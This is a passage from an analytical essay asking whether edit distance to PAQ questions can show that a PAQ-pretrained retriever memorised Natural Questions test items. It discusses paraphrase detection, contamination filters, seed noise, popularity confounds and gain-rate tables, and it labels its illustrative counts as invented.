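If a researcher cuts a ten-word question into four pieces, three edits can change at most three of them, so any text within three edits of the question must contain at least one piece unchanged. An exact search for each piece will therefore find that text. But a piece such as "who is the" occurs in far too many places to check.

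SoftMatcha 2 searches directly for changed wording. It starts with words similar to the first word of the query and extends each of them word by word, allowing substitutions, insertions and deletions. After each step, it drops every variant that never occurs in the collection, which keeps the search manageable. Yoneda and colleagues report that 95% of such searches on FineWeb-Edu took less than 0.28 seconds, so looking up all 3,610 NQ questions should take minutes. But the index took 54 hours to build and fills 21.6 terabytes.

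They also measured what exact search misses. In a sample of 2,564 problems from seven benchmarks, exact matching marked 338 as contaminated, and the softer search added 36. A check by hand found that 29 of the 36 were real contamination. Eighteen had small differences in wording or punctuation, such as an added comma, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers. Near matches therefore added about 9% to the exact ones, a small but useful gain. The share of near matches may be quite different for synthetic questions, because PAQ's models wrote many variations on each fact, whereas most copies on the web probably come from people pasting text.

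SoftMatcha 2 still doesn't return edit distances. For "olympics gold medalist", it gives the British spelling "medallist" a similarity of 89% and "olympics silver medalist" 85%, although each differs from the query by one word. A researcher would use it to collect candidates and then fill in the tables as before. SoftMatcha 2 also compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

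*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) handles that kind of variation by asking a language model for synonyms and related terms, then looking them up through infini-gram. On a test set of 301 queries, searching for the main terms alone found 69.6% of the relevant documents on average, and adding the extra terms raised this to 85.0%. The search at that stage also returns millions of irrelevant documents per query, so the system has to combine terms and filter the results. A typical query took 33 seconds on a collection of web documents, compared with 0.4 seconds for BM25. At 33 seconds per query, the NQ test set would take about 33 hours. Because the system looks for documents on the right subject, however they are worded, many of the texts it finds will share so few words with the question that edit distance is almost useless for judging whether they ask or answer the same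 thing.

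## Paraphrases the distance misses and near matches it miscounts

A complete search of PAQ gives the correct nearest distances, but anyone who uses them as evidence about memorisation also assumes that the retriever has already seen a test question if it is within a few edits of some pretraining question, and that the question is new if it is many edits from all of them. Oğuz and colleagues rely on this assumption when they call an average distance of 3.2 words "high" and take it as evidence against memorisation.

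The test understates memorisation when PAQ contains the same question in very different words, because the question looks new even though the retriever has trained on it. A similarly worded PAQ question with a different answer has the opposite effect, since it makes the test question look familiar and so overstates memorisation.

### Most known paraphrases are close in wording

The best support for the assumption comes from the 2020 overlap study by Lewis and colleagues. They found that 32.5% of the sampled test questions in NQ had a paraphrase in the training set. The figure was 33.6% for TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia websites, and 27.5% for WebQuestions, which pairs search-engine questions with answers from the database Freebase.

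They did this by hand because they expected rules and paraphrase classifiers to produce both false positives and false negatives. For each of 1,000 test questions per benchmark, annotators looked through up to 50 training questions with the same or an overlapping answer and marked any that asked the same thing. Searching by answer can find paraphrases however differently they are worded. Two annotators who judged the same 100 examples agreed on 93% of them, with a kappa of 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

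Lewis and colleagues then sorted 100 of the matching pairs by how hard they were to recognise. In 81 pairs the questions differed by one or two words, 14 took some ability to recognise a paraphrase, and 5 took deeper understanding. If PAQ's paraphrases of NQ questions follow a similar split, a cut-off of two edits would catch about four fifths of them.

They may not be that similar. People typed both NQ's training and test questions into Google, whereas a model generated PAQ's questions from Wikipedia passages. The annotation also slightly favours close wording. When more than 50 training questions had a suitable answer, the annotators saw only the 50 that shared the most words with the test question, so they could have missed distant paraphrases of questions with common answers.

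### Paraphrases more than three edits away

The overlap study prints five randomly chosen NQ pairs. Counting the word edits in each gives a less favourable picture.

| Test question | Training question | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| who plays max voice in a goofy movie | who does max voice in a goofy movie | 1 |
| where are the cones in the eye located | where are cone cells located in the eye | 4 |
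| when will the 2018 oscar nominations be announced | when are the oscar nominations for 2018 announced | 4 |
| who has scored more goals in the premier league | most goals scored by a premier league player | 7 |
| who led the conquest of the incas in south america | conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru | 8 |

Four of the five pairs are further apart than the 3.2 words that Oğuz and colleagues called high. The two questions about cones have the same answer ("retina"), and hardly anyone would call one of them new after seeing the other. But changing "the cones" to "cone cells" takes two substitutions, and "located" moves from the end to the middle. Edit distance has no operation for moving a word, so each move counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. The same happens to "2018" in the question about the Oscars.

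These counts seem inconsistent with the 81% figure. If 81% of pairs were within two edits, a random sample of five would include at most one such pair only about once in 180 draws. The five may be unrepresentative by chance, but it seems more likely that the annotators counted differences more leniently than a program does, for example by ignoring words that had only moved. The 100 sorted pairs may also have come from all three benchmarks.

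Edit distance has a partial defence here, because it is measured to the closest training question. NQ test questions that had any paraphrase in the training set had 2.8 of them on average, and the printed one is not necessarily the closest, so some of these test questions may have a neighbour at one or two edits. PAQ also often contains several wordings of the same question.

Edit distance misses some paraphrases at any useful cut-off. For example, one quiz question asks which North Sea island was home to both St Aidan and St Cuthbert. Another question with the same answer describes Aidan founding a monastery there in 653 and adds that the island shares its name with a folk-rock band. The two questions are at least 21 word edits apart, more than the number of words in the shorter one.

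A retriever could well connect questions that a word count would miss, and the overlap study by Lewis and colleagues offers some direct evidence of this. They built two simple question-answering systems that find the most similar training question and return its answer. One matched questions by shared words, weighting rare words more heavily, and the other compared vectors from DPR's question encoder. On NQ test questions with a paraphrase in the training set, word matching answered 56.8% correctly and DPR's vectors 69.4%. The gap was about 13 points on TriviaQA and 15 on WebQuestions. Oğuz and colleagues tested the same kind of retriever as DPR, so their pretrained retriever could quite plausibly use PAQ questions that edit distance would treat as too far away to matter.

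### One edit and a different answer

Asking who won the World Cup in 1994 instead of 1998 changes one word and also the answer. Someone who had memorised only the 1998 question would not know the answer for 1994, but the edit distance between the two questions is one word, the same as for the pair about the Goofy movie.

PAQ probably contains many near matches like this, because many Wikipedia articles are written to a template. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, give the example of articles on French communes, which are almost identical apart from the commune's name and a few facts. A question generator would tend to generate the same question for each article, changing only the name. A test question about any commune would have a neighbour at distance one, even if PAQ had no question about that commune.

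The size of PAQ makes this worse. The nearest distance is a minimum over 65 million questions, and a larger collection offers more chances for an accidental near match. Adding another 65 million questions about unrelated facts would lower some distances and raise none. An average distance of 2.5 words from PAQ therefore isn't comparable to the same average from a collection twice the size.

Further out, the distance may not separate good matches from bad ones at all. For the test question "what is the meaning of the name didymus", with the answer "twin", the PAQ paper by Lewis and colleagues lists the five questions that RePAQ ranked highest. Three of them are exactly six edits away:

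| PAQ question | Stored answer | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| what does the greek word didyma mean | twin | 6 |
| what language does the name didymus come from | Greek | 6 |
| what does the word domus mean in english | home | 6 |

Only the question about "didyma" helps, and nothing in the edit count picks it out.

Wording is still somewhat informative on average, though. The PAQ paper compares test questions with RePAQ's top match using ROUGE-L, a score out of 100 for how many words two texts share in the same order. The average was 80.8 for questions RePAQ answered correctly and about 20 points lower when none of its top 50 matches had the right answer. For two ten-word questions, those averages correspond to sharing about eight words and about six. So a group of questions with a lower average distance probably contains more real paraphrases, but the average gives little idea of how many.

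### How much of NQ has a paraphrase in PAQ

Lewis and colleagues found that 89% of RePAQ's correct answers came from a paraphrase of the test question. This suggests that roughly two fifths of NQ test questions, or about 1,500, have a paraphrase in PAQ. At most 325 of these have an exact copy there, so roughly 1,200 or more appear only in reworded form.

The true figure may be higher, because RePAQ gets no credit when it finds a paraphrase whose stored answer is more or less specific than the official one, and it may also overlook some paraphrases. The figure could also be lower, because RePAQ's collection included NQ's own training questions. These probably contributed little, since RePAQ scored 46.4% with PAQ as its collection on NQ's validation set, a separate set of questions for development. The paper doesn't report how many cases the 89% is based on, so two fifths is a rough estimate.

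Both retrievers were fine-tuned on NQ, so a better measure for the memorisation question is how much PAQ adds to NQ's training set. On the validation set, the same system scored 31.8% when it could look up only NQ training questions, 14.6 points less than with PAQ. On a test set of 3,610 questions, that difference would be about 530 more questions that a system can answer by recalling a similar one, compared with the net gain of about 115 that Oğuz and colleagues had to explain.

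PAQ helps most clearly on test questions whose answers never occur in NQ's training set. These make up 36.4% of the test set, or about 1,310 questions. A system that only looks up NQ training questions cannot answer any of them, but RePAQ got 26.0% right, or about 340. A pretrained retriever that had memorised PAQ would have an advantage over the baseline on these questions.

None of this shows that the retriever remembered the paraphrases, and the baseline probably succeeded on most of them anyway, as it did on the exact copies. But there were several times as many paraphrases as it would take to explain the gain, and edit distance could miss many of them. If the 81% from the overlap study held for PAQ's 1,200 reworded questions, about 230 of them, twice the net gain, would have no paraphrase within two edits.

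### How much memory survives a change of wording

A distant paraphrase in the training data matters only if the model retains something useful from training on it. Shilov and colleagues measured this for language models in work first posted in 2024 as *Mosaic Memory* and later expanded.

They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and added each one, along with several altered copies, to the text used to continue training a language model. Then they measured how reliably someone could tell from the model's output probabilities which passages it had trained on. They repeated the experiment with exact copies so that they could express the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of that of an exact one. A value of 0.5 means that two altered copies have the same effect as one exact copy.

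Across four models, a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. The table gives more detail for one of the models, GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Change to the copy | Worth, relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced by plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
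| 10% of tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15% of tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 20% of tokens replaced at random | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Shilov and colleagues conclude that these models mostly memorise wording rather than meaning. A copy with 15% of its tokens replaced by random ones, which badly damages the meaning, left a stronger trace than any of the paraphrases. The paraphrases that left the strongest trace also reused the most wording. GPT-4o kept about 29% of the original's four-token sequences, while Llama-3-8B kept only about 8%. In most experiments, the trace weakened as the Levenshtein distance grew.

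This suggests that edit distance measures roughly the right thing. If retrievers memorise as these language models do, a question with a close neighbour in PAQ should benefit more from pretraining than one with only a distant paraphrase there.

This makes it hard to justify any sharp line between seen and new questions. An edit distance of 3.2 words is about a third of a nine-word question. By the values above, a copy with that much replaced would have between 0.19 and 0.34 of the effect of an exact copy, so three to five of them would leave as strong a trace as one exact copy. Several paraphrases of the same question could easily add up to that, but the nearest distance reflects only one of them. Counting the PAQ questions within, say, four edits would be a useful addition.

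The experiment's setting was quite different from retrieval. It used long passages and fairly small models trained to predict the next token, which rewards remembering the exact wording. Shilov and colleagues say that larger models trained from scratch might retain more of the meaning. A bi-encoder's training instead rewards matching a question to its passage, and two paraphrases of a question share a passage. The earlier comparison between DPR's vectors and word matching is consistent with this. I expect a retriever's memory to carry over to paraphrases better than these numbers suggest, but nobody seems to have measured it in the same way.

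### String filters and semantic duplicates

Developers of language models face a related problem when they search for matching text to remove benchmark questions from their training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested how well this works on semantic duplicates, which are training items equivalent in content to a test item, whatever their wording.

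They searched about 260 gigabytes of the public training data for the language model Olmo 3, including all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. For each benchmark item, they used vectors to find the most similar training texts, then asked the language model Gemini 3 Flash whether each was a duplicate. A stronger model checked the pairs Gemini flagged. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. Search depth mattered here too, because the single closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems.

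They then ran the confirmed duplicates through the filters developers use. The most effective was the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, which searches for shared 50-character strings. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

Edit distance would almost certainly do better than these filters on NQ. The filters look for long stretches of identical text, such as 13 words in a row, and a nine-word question is too short to match. Spiesberger and colleagues also define duplicates broadly, counting a training item if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differed and only the underlying algorithm was the same. Factual questions have no close equivalent of that. The result is a reason for caution about text matching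 in general, but the 6.5% is not an estimate of how many paraphrases edit distance would find.

### Gains on questions with no duplicate

The second half of the study is a bigger problem for the 2021 argument. Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement carried over. MuSR consists of murder mysteries and ZebraLogic of logic puzzles.

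| Benchmark and training items | Accuracy before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3%, 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 36.9% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1%, 49.3–50.7% |
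| MBPP, exact duplicates | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points both on mysteries it had seen in some form and on mysteries it had never seen in any form. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed its accuracy, so practice on the same general subject doesn't explain the gain.

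Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic amount of duplication, replacing 500 of 10,000 training examples with semantic duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries, four per mystery. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

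The study calls this pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that training on duplicates of some items improves the score on the rest of the same benchmark but not on related ones. The evidence for it is mixed. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and about half of that benchmark was already in Olmo 3's training data. On MBPP, the related benchmark improved too, which looks more like ordinary learning. MuSR fits the pattern best, but Olmo 3 scores close to chance on its related benchmark, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence that nothing transferred.

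Even so, the possibility matters for retrievers, because shallow generalisation is neither memorisation nor a general improvement. The model cannot have memorised answers to mysteries it never saw, but what it learned may help only with mysteries the same program constructed in the same way.

PAQ could have had a similar effect. Models trained on NQ shaped it, so its 65 million questions show what an NQ question looks like and which kinds of passage answer one. If the pretrained retriever learned to favour the kinds of passage that NQ's annotators tended to mark, it would find the right passages for additional test questions that resemble nothing in PAQ and are a long edit distance from their nearest PAQ question. Oğuz and colleagues would count those gains as evidence that pretraining "improves retrieval performance in a more general way", but the gains might disappear on another benchmark.

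Long distances therefore cannot separate shallow from general improvement, even when measured accurately. Results on other benchmarks can, and Oğuz and colleagues report some. On MS MARCO, which uses Bing queries and passages from the web, pretraining on PAQ raised the score by 2.3 to 3.8 points out of 100 for four base models. Some of that gain may come from a second round of training that the pretrained retrievers apparently had. KILT is a weaker check because all its tasks search Wikipedia and one of them is NQ itself. The baseline had also learned NQ's patterns in fine-tuning, which left less for PAQ to add. It is therefore unlikely that the whole gain was shallow, but part of it could be.

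### Adding a judgement of meaning

Paraphrases and false near matches are easier to deal with than shallow generalisation. The test can keep the edit distance, and a person or a language model can also judge whether the test question and its nearest pretraining question mean the same thing. Each test question then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the pair is close in edit distance and whether it matches in meaning.

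| | PAQ has a question with the same meaning | PAQ has no question with the same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Few edits** | Near copy, as with Max's voice in the Goofy movie | False near match, as with the 1994 and 1998 World Cups |
| **Many edits** | Missed paraphrase, as with the cones in the eye | New question |

Edit distance alone gives only the rows, and memorising questions can help only in the left-hand column.

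Some candidates should come from a search by answer rather than by wording. PAQ stores an answer with every question, so a researcher can follow the overlap study and collect the PAQ questions whose answer matches, contains or is part of the test question's answer. This finds distant paraphrases and leaves out the question about the 1998 World Cup. Allowing partial matches keeps pairs such as "1972" and "December 1972". Common answers such as "England" will produce far too many candidates, but a vector search can select the most similar hundred or so.

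A language model can then judge each pair, and Spiesberger and colleagues give some idea of how often it would be wrong. They compared Gemini 3 Flash's judgements with their own labels on 190 pairs of programming problems:

- It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that were identical or stated the same task in different words.
- When the test problem was only a special case or a part of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs.
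- It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

Short factual questions are probably easier to compare than programming problems, so the rates may well be better for NQ. The weakness is likely to be similar, though, because PAQ questions are often slightly more or less specific than the test questions they resemble.

The 5.5% error rate applies to each pair, and a test question has many candidates. If the judge wrongly accepted 5.5% of pairs independently, a new question with 100 candidates would have a 99.6% chance of at least one false match, so almost every new question would appear to have a paraphrase in PAQ. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge could wrongly accept only about one pair in 2,000.

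Spiesberger and colleagues also trained smaller models to judge matches, and these accepted fewer false ones. The MBPP model wrongly accepted 3 of 420 non-duplicates and found 89% of the duplicates. The CodeForces model wrongly accepted 3 of 384 and found 84%. Even at a rate of 3 in 420, a new question with 100 candidates would have about an even chance of at least one false match. Gemini also supplied the reference labels for this comparison, so the figures measure how well the small models agree with Gemini rather than how often they are right.

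Checking the accepted pairs by hand corrects most of these errors. The gained, lost and still-missed questions probably number about a thousand, and a person needs to confirm only one paraphrase for each, which would take a few days at most. Two people should judge a sample independently, since even the expert annotators in the overlap study disagreed on 7 pairs in 100.

If there are too many questions to check, a researcher can correct the totals instead. Let $o$ be the share of questions in a group for which the judge reports a paraphrase. From a hand-checked sample, let $s$ be the share of questions with a real paraphrase for which it reports one, and $f$ the share of questions without a real paraphrase for which it reports one anyway. The true share $p$ is then approximately

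$$p = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$, if the judge reports a paraphrase for 60% of the gained questions, the corrected share is about 53%. The sample should include questions from every group, because the judge may make more mistakes on obscure questions, which are probably more common among those a retriever fails.

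## Comparing the right groups of questions

The conclusions a researcher can draw about memorisation from the edit distances depend on which groups of questions they compare, even after they have found the nearest PAQ question for every NQ test question and discarded the false near matches.

Oğuz and colleagues stress that the gained questions are further from PAQ (3.2 or 3.3 words) than the questions on which both retrievers succeed (2.5 words). But the pretrained retriever could not have produced gains in the second group, whether from memory or from better searching, because the baseline had already found a correct passage for every question in it.

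Because of PAQ's filter, questions close to PAQ also tend to be easy for retrievers like DPR. The baseline missed only about 5% of the exact copies, compared with 22% of the whole test set. Most near questions are therefore in the group on which both retrievers succeed, and they lower that group's average edit distance. The gained questions all come from the baseline's misses, which tend to be further from PAQ. A gap between 2.5 and 3.3 could easily appear if memorisation had contributed nothing, and quite possibly if it had contributed a lot.

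### Gained against still-missed questions

The baseline missed about 780 of the 3,610 test questions, so the pretrained retriever had room to improve on all of them. It got some right and missed the rest. If it was relying on memorised questions, the ones it got right should be closer to PAQ than the ones it still missed.

In the 2021 table they are slightly further away, at 3.2 or 3.3 words compared with 3.1. This difference supports Oğuz and colleagues better than the comparison they stress, though they report the 3.1 but don't discuss it.

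The support is only moderate, because the difference is small and the paper gives no group sizes. If there were 168 gained and 612 still-missed questions, and the distances in each group had a standard deviation of two words, the difference between the averages would have a margin of error of about 0.34 words. The gained questions could then really be a quarter of a word closer to PAQ than the still-missed ones, but probably not half a word closer.

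### From averages to a gain rate

Comparing the right groups doesn't cure the weakness of averages. Suppose the pretrained retriever gained 200 questions, of which 40 were near copies averaging 0.5 edits and the other 160 averaged 3.9:

$$\frac{40 \times 0.5 + 160 \times 3.9}{200} \approx 3.2$$

That matches one of the published values. If the 580 still-missed questions included no near copies, their average could still be 3.1. Judging by the two averages, closeness would seem to make no difference, even though the retriever would have gained every near copy it could and only 22% of the other questions (160 of 740).

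It is more informative to sort the baseline's misses by distance and calculate what share of them the pretrained retriever gained. For a band of distances $B$, the gain rate is

$$g(B) = \frac{\text{gained questions in } B}{\text{gained questions in } B + \text{still-missed questions in } B}$$

If the retriever memorised PAQ questions, the gain rate should be high at short edit distances and lower further out. If the improvement is unrelated to PAQ's wording, the rate should be roughly the same at all distances, or at least not rise sharply near zero.

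### A worked example

The counts in this table are invented. They add up to the published scores of 78.4% and 81.6%, with 52 lost questions, but are not meant to match the published average distances. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small groups.

| Nearest distance, in words | Missed by the baseline | Gained | Gain rate | 95% interval |
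|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 60 | 18 | 30% | 20–43% |
| 2–3 | 300 | 66 | 22% | 18–27% |
| 4 or more | 420 | 84 | 20% | 16–24% |
| All | 780 | 168 | 22% | |

A PAQ question four or more words away is the least likely to have helped, so the 20% in the third row can serve as an estimate of how often the retriever gains a question without a close neighbour. At that rate, it would have gained 12 of the 60 nearest questions and 60 of the next 300. It actually gained 18 and 66, six more in each band, so closeness accounts for 12 of the 168 gained questions, or 7%.

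The 95% interval around the 12 runs from about −9 to 33 when it includes the sampling error in all three rates. The data would therefore be compatible with closeness having no effect or explaining a fifth of the gained questions, but not with it explaining most of them. The baseline missed only 60 questions within one edit of PAQ, so gaining all of these near copies would still leave nearly half of the net gain of 116 unexplained.

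This comparison depends on the 20% floor, which may be too high. Some of the distant questions may have paraphrases in PAQ that edit distance missed, and the retriever may have gained them from memory. If the rate without help from memory were 15%, memory would account for 51 of the 168 gains. If it were 10%, memory would account for 90. A flat gain rate is good evidence that closely worded neighbours contribute little, but much weaker evidence about memory in general. Judging the pairs for meaning, as well as counting edits, helps by removing known paraphrases from the distant band.

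The first interval is wide mostly because the nearest band has only 60 questions. Training more retrievers wouldn't add questions, but including NQ's validation set would. Lewis and colleagues' 2020 overlap study lists 8,757 questions in that set, more than twice as many as in the test set. If the same share of them falls in the nearest band, using both sets would bring that band to about 200 questions and narrow its interval to about six points on either side. Developers often use the validation set to choose between versions of a model, so scores on it may be slightly too high, but this affects both retrievers.

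### How many questions flip by chance

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and a retriever trained with a different seed will succeed on a slightly different set of questions. Some of the 168 gained questions therefore reflect the choice of seed rather than a real improvement, since a baseline trained with a different seed might have succeeded on them too.

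The total score is a poor guide to how many questions switch between success and failure from one run to another. *You Only Need One Model for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) reports that the average Recall@100 over three fine-tuning runs on NQ had a standard error of 0.1 points or less at every stage. But hundreds of questions can switch between two runs without changing the total, as long as roughly equal numbers switch each way.

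Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, show that this can be misleading. They compared two sizes of BERT on MNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Only the larger model was right on 7% of items, and only the smaller one was right on 4.5%. But when they fine-tuned the smaller model twice with different seeds, the two copies disagreed on about 8% of items while their accuracies differed by only 0.1 points, so most of the apparent trade-off between the two sizes was noise.

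If two NQ baselines also disagreed on 8% of questions, that would be about 290, or 145 in each direction. The number gained by chance would then exceed the net gain of about 115. The real figure for retrievers could be quite different. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks. The share of predictions that changed between two seeds ranged from about 2% to 32%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by only about a quarter of a percentage point, yet 5% of the predictions changed.

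Chance flips are probably spread unevenly over the distances. Baselines usually succeed on questions close to PAQ, so when one misses such a question, the miss is more likely to be bad luck, and another baseline would often succeed. This regression to the mean can raise the gain rate at short distances even without memorisation.

A second baseline, trained with a different seed but with the same overall score, shows this effect. The next table gives invented results for the second baseline on the 780 questions that the first missed.

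| Nearest distance, in words | Missed by the first baseline | Found by the pretrained retriever | Found by the second baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 60 | 18 (30%) | 12 (20%) | 6 (10%) |
| 2–3 | 300 | 66 (22%) | 18 (6%) | 48 (16%) |
| 4 or more | 420 | 84 (20%) | 22 (5%) | 62 (15%) |
| All | 780 | 168 | 52 | 116 |

The pretrained retriever's advantage over the second baseline is 10 points in the nearest band, and 16 and 15 points in the others, so it no longer rises at short distances. If it still did, memorisation would be a better explanation. The first table alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

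The first baseline is used only to choose the questions. Because neither of the other two retrievers influenced the choice, the comparison between them is fair. Training with more seeds would help further. Zhong and colleagues trained 50 models of each size and recorded how often they got each item right, which gives a success rate for each item instead of a single success or failure. This test needs fewer than 50 retrievers. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that even one extra training run helped predict which of a model's answers would change on retraining, though in chemistry rather than retrieval.

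Fine-tuning needs less computing power than pretraining. Oğuz and colleagues used eight graphics processors for fine-tuning and 64 for pretraining on PAQ. A researcher can easily fine-tune the same PAQ-pretrained retriever several times, but this doesn't capture the randomness in the pretraining itself. That randomness may matter, because *MultiContrievers* (2024) compared 25 retrievers that differed only in their random seeds and found that their rankings changed from one dataset to another. The seed that did best on NQ did worst on FiQA, a set of financial questions. For language models, Zhong and colleagues found that changing the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed altered only about another 2% of predictions, which is some reassurance that repeated fine-tuning captures most of the noise.

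### Popular topics

Questions near PAQ may differ from distant ones in other ways that affect the gain rate. For example, the near ones are probably about better-known subjects, because PAQ came from passages that people were likely to ask about.

Retrievers also do better on questions about common subjects. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, turned facts from the database Wikidata into simple questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?". A DPR retriever trained on NQ had a correct passage in its top 20 for 80.1% of NQ questions but only 49.7% of these, compared with 72.0% for BM25 keyword search. DPR did well on the most common subjects, measured by how many Wikipedia links point to them, and got much worse as subjects became rarer. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) still describes a systematic weakness of retrievers on rare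 subjects.

When a baseline misses a question about a famous subject, the correct passage may be just outside the top 20, where a small general improvement is enough to bring it in. The gain rate would then be higher near PAQ even if the retriever had memorised nothing. In this invented breakdown of the first and last bands from the worked example, popularity explains the entire difference:

| | 0–1 words from PAQ | 4 or more words from PAQ |
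|---|---|---|
| Popular subjects | 16 of 48 gained (33%) | 28 of 84 gained (33%) |
| Rare subjects | 2 of 12 gained (17%) | 56 of 336 gained (17%) |
| All | 18 of 60 gained (30%) | 84 of 420 gained (20%) |

Distance makes no difference within each row of subjects. The totals differ because four fifths of the near questions are about popular subjects, compared with one fifth of the distant ones.

Educational testing has an old method for this problem. Testers want to know whether an exam item is unusually easy for one group of students, given their ability, so they compare students of similar ability and pool the results. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, point out that a benchmark item some models have memorised is an item of just this kind. The standard procedure, named after Mantel and Haenszel, works equally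 well for comparing near and distant questions within levels of popularity. At level $k$, let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the near questions gained and still missed, $c_k$ and $d_k$ the distant questions gained and still missed, and $n_k$ their total. The pooled odds ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / n_k}$$

A ratio of 1 means that closeness makes no difference once popularity is held fixed. In the example the ratio is exactly 1, whereas the totals alone give 1.7. A researcher could sort real questions by the number of Wikipedia links to the subject, as Sciavolino and colleagues did.

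The bias can also run in the other direction. Sciavolino and colleagues trained one retriever on PAQ and another on NQ, then tested both on their Wikidata questions. The PAQ retriever scored 59.3% and the NQ one 45.1%, so PAQ seems to help a good deal with rare subjects. If many of the distant NQ questions concern rare subjects, PAQ could raise the gain rate at long distances for reasons largely unrelated to closely worded questions. That would hide an effect of memorisation at short distances. It isn't obvious in advance which bias is larger, so it is better to measure popularity than to assume that it inflates the apparent role of memory.

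### Closeness to NQ's own training questions

Test questions close to PAQ also tend to be close to NQ's training set, on which both retrievers were fine-tuned. The effect of this shared training cancels out only if both retrievers benefit from it equally. Pretraining on PAQ may help a retriever learn more from each NQ example, in which case it would gain extra questions near the NQ training set. Those questions would also be near PAQ, so the gain-rate table would make memorisation of NQ look like memorisation of PAQ.

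The remedy is to measure a second distance, from each test question to its closest NQ training question. With 58,880 usable training questions, this takes about 213 million comparisons, less than a thousandth of the number for PAQ. The most useful test questions have a close neighbour in only one of the two sets. If the gain rate is high for questions close to PAQ but far from NQ's training set, PAQ is the more likely source.

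The overlap study by Lewis and colleagues allows a check by meaning, because it provides 1,000 test questions with human labels for whether NQ's training set contains a paraphrase. The baseline would miss only about 216 of them, and at the example's gain rate the pretrained retriever would gain about 47 of those. That is too few to divide by distance and popularity as well, but enough to show whether the edit distances agree with human judgement.

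Dividing the questions by PAQ distance, NQ distance and popularity at once would leave some groups almost empty. Logistic regression avoids this by estimating the separate effect of each variable on the odds of a gain:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{gained})}{1 - P(\text{gained})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{near PAQ} + \beta_2\,\text{near NQ} + \beta_3\,\text{popularity} + \beta_4\,\text{length}$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures what closeness to PAQ adds when the other variables are equal. With 168 gained questions, the data can support a model of this size but not one with dozens of variables. Questions about popular subjects tend to be near both PAQ and NQ, and the more strongly these properties are correlated, the wider the interval around $\beta_1$ will be.

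### Were the familiar items simply easier?

Matching questions on popularity and length doesn't rule out other reasons why some might be easier. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, faced the same problem with benchmarks of short programming exercises, and tried to measure difficulty using models trained on other data.

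They searched two large training collections, the Pile and the Stack, for programs similar to the reference solution for each exercise. They measured similarity by edit distance and with a plagiarism detector that compares program structure and ignores variable names, then gave each exercise the higher of the two scores. Accuracy was strongly related to similarity. On the Python exercises in MBPP, the language model StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 72% of the exercises in the top tenth by similarity to its training data and 22% of those in the bottom tenth.

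StarCoderBase's training data, the Stack, contained perfect matches for 104 of the 500 exercises. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of these and 33.8% of the rest. To find out whether the 104 were easier, Riddell and colleagues used CodeGen-NL-16B, which was trained on the Pile, where only two of the 104 had a perfect match. CodeGen-NL solved 19.6% of all the exercises but 11.5% of the 104, so these seem to have been harder than average for a model that had mostly not seen them. This is fairly convincing evidence that familiarity helped StarCoderBase, although the 11.5% represents only 12 exercises.

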